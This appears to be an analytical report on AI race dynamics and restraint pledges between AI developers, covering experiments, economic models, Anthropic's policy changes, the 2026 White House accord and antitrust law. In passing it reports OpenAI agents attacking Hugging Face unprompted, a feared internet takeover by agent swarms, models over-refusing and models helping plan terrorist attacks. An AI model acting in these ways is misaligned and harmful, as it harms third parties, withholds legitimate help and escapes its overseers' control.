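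Other experiments also show that talking increases cooperation. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain people's choices. On average, the chance to meet and talk raises cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Across 45 measured effects, cooperation was on average about one standard deviation higher with communication than without it (d = 1.01). If the results follow a bell curve, the average with communication is higher than about 84 per cent of the results without it. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46).

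The form of communication also matters. In one experiment, players paying into a common fund could announce how much they might give and revise the figure as others responded. These announcements had almost no net effect. Chat and face-to-face talk raised contributions more than letting players punish each other did. A bare statement of intent may therefore be much weaker than a conversation in which people can agree on a plan and give reasons for it.

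Punishments and rewards also increase cooperation. *Reward, punishment and cooperation* reports average effects of 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that could be due to chance. *Institutions and cooperation*, a study of six decades of experiments, finds that sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, as states and firms did in the historical cases. The number of players had no consistent effect, which is mildly encouraging for pledges among more than two parties.

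In a 2018 survey of experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be self-enforcing, but many still cheat. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating makes sense even for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do. The condition δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) is therefore best read as a minimum, and a pledge that barely meets it will probably fail.

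All this evidence comes from games with stakes that are tiny compared with the value of an AI company. Sally found that the size of the stakes had the opposite effect from the one self-interest predicts, but someone who gives up $4 to keep a promise might still not give up a company's lead. Executives also answer to investors, who made no promise and may feel no guilt.

### A race without promises

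In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play a game in which each ran a company in an AI race. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps.

Unsafe also earned more points in the short run. Against a Safe rival, a company earned 2.4 points by choosing Unsafe and 1 by choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 points by choosing Unsafe and 0.6 by choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

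Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything it had earned in the race. Its chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules make restraint very fragile. The table gives average earnings in points for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
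|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each company, if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A company that chooses Unsafe once against a rival that never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| That rival | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the companies had nothing to gain from restraining each other. At 60 or 90 per cent, mutual restraint was far better than an all-out race, but a company could still win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once.

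The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and included 338 in their main analysis. Participants received £2 and could earn up to £5 more. In their main predictions, registered in advance, the researchers expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and expected a person's general appetite for risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels.

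The rate was higher, at 64 per cent, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. But the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group. Something other than the level of risk may therefore explain the difference.

The clearest pattern in the researchers' exploratory analysis was that people responded in kind. In the simpler versions of this analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which is enough to raise a 45 per cent chance to 65 per cent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

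The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. The effect appears only in the two more complicated versions of the analysis, and only for rounds after both players had chosen Safe. It is statistically significant in one (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In the simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. None of these patterns shows cause and effect, because earlier choices influence both a player's position and the opponent's next move.

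Participants could not send messages or make promises, so the experiment tests the pressure a pledge would face, not whether a pledge holds. If people mostly respond in kind, a promise that gets both sides to start safely might have a lasting effect, but a single breach could also lead to more. Adding a round of messages to the game would test for these effects. The game also left out harm to others, since a company that chose Unsafe could ruin only itself.

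### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, human participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, GPT-5-nano 17 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. People varied far more among themselves than most of the models did from one race to the next.

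Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That is roughly what two identical players should do under the payoffs in the table. The other models responded to risk in quite different ways.

These results are a poor guide to how an AI system would treat a pledge, because the models could not communicate either and their choices depended heavily on their instructions. Among the models tested for this effect, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

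It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

### Why the companies race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any company's AI destroys the value of all three. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so in the main scenario each month of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe.

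Suppose one company considers finishing a month sooner.

1. Its profits arrive a month earlier, which is worth 0.25 per cent of what it stands to earn.
2. It becomes more likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market, which is worth another 2.5 per cent. Its rivals lose what it gains.
3. It adds to the danger, but only a third as much as if all three companies had sped up.

Let V be the reduction in danger when all three companies take a month longer, measured as cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over time. A single company will slow down only if a third of V is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least about 8.3 per cent. In general the condition is

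**V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π,**

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every company, no company gains on another and the whole of V counts. Slowing down is then worthwhile if V is at least r (0.25 per cent), about one thirty-third of the level that a racing company requires.

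In Gan's main scenario, racing companies spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06 per cent, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. The period still ends within six years, despite the near halt in capability research, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

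One company's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If it alone slows to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

All three companies would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the slow pace. At that pace V is only 0.25 per cent, so a company that sped up would weigh a gain of 2.75 per cent against about 0.08 per cent in added danger.

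But the companies in Gan's model choose their pace once and cannot react if another speeds up, so the result is close to that of a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The model shows that a pledge on speed would fail without retaliation or penalties, but not whether retaliation could save it, because Gan leaves the effects of detection and response to a companion paper.

The inputs are assumed scenarios. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets κ so that racing companies choose to spend 50 per cent on research. The 18 months is therefore something the model assumes, while the 69 months follows from that and the other assumptions. Changing them makes a large difference:

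| Scenario | Takeoff period when companies race | Chance of catastrophe when they race |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario, three companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 15 months | 81% |
| A month's lead matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |

If a full-speed race carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the main scenario.

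A pledge to devote more computing power to safety would also fall short if, like the White House accord of September 2026, it did not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan calculates that if every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would then be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same share for safety.

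Gan finds one other way to slow the companies to the pace they would keep under the common rule, which is for each to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would be tempted to speed up. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

### Models in which restraint can last

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has an assumed 15 per cent chance of losing control of the technology, which would greatly harm both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm to each state from a loss of control is C, which can be greater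 than 1.

For two equally capable states, and a fairly predictable race (σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Each state keeps a mutual pause if C is at least | Each state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

In the top row, where the loser gets nothing, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause without a pledge if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each state prefers to do what its rival does. A pledge could be very useful in that range, because neither state wants to break it but each may fear that the other will. Even a pledge with no penalty for breaking it might be enough to reassure them.

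A mutual pause is harder to keep if one state is behind. Suppose W is 1 and the leader would have a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader would keep a mutual pause if C were at least 0.4, but the trailing state would do so only if C were at least 2.8.

The states in this model also give up less by pausing than they would under a lasting moratorium, because neither has to forgo the prize permanently. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins safely.

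In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that can respond to each other by changing their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, below a firm's top speed of 1. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

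The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. Racing is also more profitable for both of them, so neither wants a pledge, even if the public does.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, there are two stable outcomes. Both firms may race, or both may keep level with safety knowledge because each expects the other to race if it does.
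- Above (1 − g)α, restraint remains stable and a permanent race does not.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Between them, a pledge could help the firms settle on restraint, but slowing down alone would not work against a rival determined to race.

This assumes that each firm can see how capable the other's AI is. Companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks the pledge can build a lead during the lag and keep it even if its rival then starts racing. In the middle range, restraint is stable only if the lag is short enough. Restraint is unstable below that range however short the lag is, and above it restraint can survive any lag.

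The longest detection lag at which restraint still holds rises sharply with the danger of the technology. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, it is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. More dangerous technology leaves more time to detect a breach because the firm that breaks the pledge also has more to fear. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company.

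### How much winning is worth

These models differ mainly in how much they assume winning is worth compared with the shared danger. In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and a company loses only what it stood to earn if there is a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, losing control can be much worse than winning is good. If C is 0, so that a catastrophe only wipes out a state's gains, two equal states will race whenever W is above about 0.39, and the model gives much the same answer as Gan's.

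In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a disaster costs the firms only their profits, yet restraint can last. The leading firm earns higher profits for as long as it stays ahead, but no single prize settles the contest, and a rival can retaliate by racing.

The assumption that fits AI companies depends partly on who makes the decisions. Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone, including their own families, should treat C as very large. Investors may count only the money they could lose, which is closer to Gan's assumption.

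The models also assume that people respond sensibly to the level of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants did not seem to, since they chose Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They were playing for a few pounds, so governments and companies might take more care.

Even careful decision-makers may disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs of growing concern about losing control, but a mutual pause requires each side's estimate of C to pass its own threshold. A pledge between a worried company and an unworried one therefore depends on the unworried one, which will be tempted to race even if its rival keeps its word.

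## What AI developers have pledged and what happened

As of early December 2026, no two frontier developers appear to have publicly made a restraint-only pledge to each other. Some companies have promised restraint unilaterally or on conditions involving their rivals, and some have signed joint statements addressed to the public or a government.

| Date | Promise | Kind | What the companies would not do | Position in early December 2026 |
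|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's safety policy | Unilateral | Train or release models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic weakened it in February 2026 |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Joint | Build or release a model that passes the company's own risk limits | No penalties |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy | Conditional on a lead over rivals | The same as in 2023 | In force |
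| June 2026 | Anthropic's statement on a verified pause | Conditional on rivals pausing | Continue frontier development at full speed | Condition not met |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Joint | Nothing that limits pace | In force, no penalties |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Unilateral | Begin a large training run, or use new models at once to build better ones | Under way |
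| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic's statement on cryptography | Joint | Publish their methods | A few hours or days old |

### A promise one company made alone

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held back its first chatbot before it had a policy on withholding models. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that the company, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release for more safety tests because he did not want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

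In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to halt training if its safeguards fell short. Nobody promised Anthropic anything in return. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, hoped that rivals would feel pressure to make similar promises and that governments would eventually write binding rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

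A company can rewrite a promise it made alone. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised.

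The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it thought its models were unsafe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped for a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He thought that if one company alone stopped training frontier models, it would lose its "real credibility" as a voice on the dangers. Anthropic also argued that withholding its model does little good if competitors are releasing dangerous ones.

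Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, was that the promise had created pressure for internal risk assessments to understate what the models could do. Anthropic judged for itself when the promise applied, so an honest finding of danger could have stopped its work. A pledge between two companies would create the same pressure if each assessed its own models.

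The journalist Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer that it would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" commit to certain practices alone than that it "cannot". He thought the company had admitted that even the developer apparently most committed to safety could not be trusted to hold back. He hoped this would strengthen the case for rules that companies cannot discard.

Hashim is right that Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic's argument about consequences is harder to dismiss, but it may be overstated. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals but still makes a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would.

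Anthropic is not known to have halted a training run under the old policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the promise because a halt was near. Keeping the promise had certainly become more expensive. Anthropic was a start-up in 2022, but by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in November it raised $81 billion.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the revised policy, Anthropic will still keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals, since it can then wait with little risk of being overtaken. The commitments no longer apply when the race is close, which is when a company has the most reason to skip precautions. If two rivals adopted this policy, the commitments would never bind both at once, because only one can be well ahead of the other.

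Anthropic also decides what counts as a substantial lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic did show restraint while it was ahead, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

In June 2026, Anthropic described a different condition in an essay about recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading companies verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

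"We expect" is weaker than "we will", but this condition could still lead to a mutual pause if every leading developer adopted it. Each company would be waiting for the others to pause, so they would need to agree on a starting date. Anthropic recognised that they would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Tech Trenches called the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That description has been accurate so far, since no other leading developer appears to have made a matching promise.

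An earlier attempt to start a pause failed for much the same reason. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their most advanced training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

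### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish the levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

The commitments were a joint promise of restraint by an unusually wide group of companies, including a Chinese developer. But each company set its own limits and judged whether it had reached them, and the signatories created no penalties. By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published safety policies of the promised kind. Anthropic, a signatory, still loosened its policy a few months later. Because a signatory could change its own limits, the others would have struggled to show that it had broken its word.

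### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not commit the companies to slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

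His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check from inside whether it was following its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

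Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic's immediate promise was therefore to do something, give outsiders access, rather than to refrain from something. The restraint came in the second step, which required its rivals to take part.

Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that his company would admit evaluators too. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, also reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with the call. But neither Altman nor Musk named a model he would not train or a date before which he would not release one. Either could therefore have continued at full speed without breaking a specific promise.

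Some observers suspected commercial motives. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said investors were being asked to pay for its "safety credibility". A company that profits from a reputation for restraint can still be sincere, and the profit may even help it keep its word if investors would notice a breach.

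On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, the companies were also working on an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create this body without relying on the US government to lead.

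### The White House accord

President Trump had called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he nevertheless signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

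- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways"
- have an internal team make sure that these controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The companies would also meet to set standards and best practices. All of these are commitments to do something. The clause on hacking comes closest to requiring restraint, but it concerns how the models behave, and a company could comply with it while developing AI as fast as it liked. The accord therefore could not slow a race to develop AI even if every signatory honoured it.

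Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor without breaking its pledge.

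The accord may still be useful. The leaders signed on to specific duties, and the text acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Auditors could also check later promises of restraint, if the companies ever make them.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Safety research was exempt.

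UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks the year before.

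The training delay could set Anthropic back much more than it benefits the public. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. During the delay, rivals can keep training and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are ready. The company also released new models in September and on 9 November, so customers saw no interruption. Anthropic had already disclosed in a filing for investors on 26 October that it was postponing pretraining for more than a month.

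That filing also makes the delay more believable. A company that lies to investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, so the author accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Securities law does not, however, oblige the company to extend the delay or repeat it. The 14-day wait is harder to judge because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and much work could plausibly be classed as either.

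Such steps follow a strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic aims to be a leading company so that others will copy its safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, while Anthropic's own standards remain "woefully inadequate". Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and Kaplan had argued in February against stopping alone.

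A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes limits that would rise in stages as safety methods improved. Before moving to the next stage, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people could see and understand what its model was doing.

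This comes close to proposing a restraint-only pledge among several companies, since each would promise not to cross a line before meeting the conditions. OpenAI recognised that without common rules, cautious companies would lose to reckless ones. But it did not explain what would happen to a company that crossed the line early or what role governments would play. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure a model's intelligence, which is already in dispute.

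Other critics think a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. The journalist Reed Albergotti notes that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so if the labs spent less on competing to build the next one, investors could more easily see how they might become profitable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this account because the debate about AI rules is so public, and businesses lose influence as an issue becomes politically important.

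If Albergotti is right, a pledge to slow down would be easier to keep than the models of AI races imply, because mutual restraint would save each company money. The Silicon Valley hiring agreements lasted for a similar reason. But a pledge that saves the companies money also looks more like a cartel, so critics would have more reason to ask who bears the cost.

### The statement on cryptography

The nearest thing to a two-sided restraint pledge is the joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic issued on 5 December 2026. Each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the US government. In the version published by OpenAI, the companies describe what they are doing:

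- They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.

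In the first two points, the companies describe restraint they currently exercise but do not promise each other to continue it. They give no end date and set up no checks or penalties. If OpenAI published its methods next month, it would contradict the joint statement without breaking any stated promise to Anthropic. The companies also did not agree to stop looking for weaknesses, because they argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

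Neither company has much reason to publish. A company that did might win scientific credit, but it could also help people attack systems that it and its customers use, and it would anger the government it has been consulting. The temptation to break the pledge is probably close to zero, as it was for India and Pakistan's pledge to spare nuclear sites. If both companies stay silent, their silence will show little about whether they could keep a promise to delay a profitable model. Outsiders would notice publication at once, but they cannot see who inside each company has access to the findings.

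The same two companies had already tested each other's models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of tests to avoid making false statements. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks. The arrangement was two-sided, but each company agreed to do something for the other rather than refrain from something, and neither had to give up a product.

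### Which agreements US antitrust law allows

A pledge between developers to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a court might see a joint pause as one.

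Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than for a formal pact, but still significant |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High, with a risk of automatic condemnation |
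| A law requires the companies to pause | Largely disappears |

The middle two rows show versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett devised. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and the other developers would be told to pause work on similar models. They would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. One company's failed test would therefore restrict another's output, even if the two had signed no agreement with each other.

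Good intentions might not make such a scheme legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company could spend years in court before getting a ruling.

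The more basic difficulty he identifies is that the features that make a pledge work also help prove an illegal agreement. A plaintiff could cite a clear commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating as evidence. The law can also make a pledge less worth keeping. In the repeated game with a temptation of 2, it took an 11 per cent chance of detection to deter a party from cheating. If legal exposure lowered each company's payoff by 1 per period while it kept the pledge, and breaking the pledge ended that loss, the required chance would rise to 33 per cent.

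In September, Amodei asked Washington for what he called "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The government would not need to take part in the talks.

OpenAI disagreed. Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane also thought the three companies could discuss safety without a waiver. Several antitrust experts agreed with him in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noting that American authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information.

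The two companies may both be right, because they seem to have been talking about different things. Rivals probably don't need a waiver to compare methods for detecting a dangerous model, but agreeing not to train one for six months would be much riskier legally. OpenAI may have recognised the difference, since it asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

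On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the suit as SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The plaintiffs say the antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too ..." (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They want an injunction and triple damages.

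The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. However, the public evidence for the alleged agreement looks weak. The executives endorsed a slower pace without specifying one, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. A more specific pledge would have been more useful for safety but also easier to attack in court.

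The waiver also met political resistance. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. His objection applies more strongly to private talks about who may build what than to sharing warnings about a dangerous fault.

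Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. A US waiver would also not resolve the issue in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

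Felstead suggested in Lawfare that American regulators could at least announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei now wants Congress to pass such limits and to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An American law would not bind developers in China, so a slowdown that included them would still require an agreement between governments.

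## Verifying and enforcing pledges on AI development

Whether governments or companies make a pledge on AI, each side needs some way to tell whether the other is keeping it. How hard that is depends mostly on what they promise. Four possible promises would leave very different evidence:

| Promise | What a breach would leave behind | How soon a rival could know |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train a model above a compute limit | Thousands of busy chips, a large electricity load, records of the job | During the run, if inspectors are on site; otherwise perhaps only at release |
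| Not to use a new model for AI research for a set time | Entries in internal logs, and what staff saw | Within days for someone inside; possibly never for anyone else |
| Not to release a model above a capability level | The model itself | The same day for the release, longer for the level |
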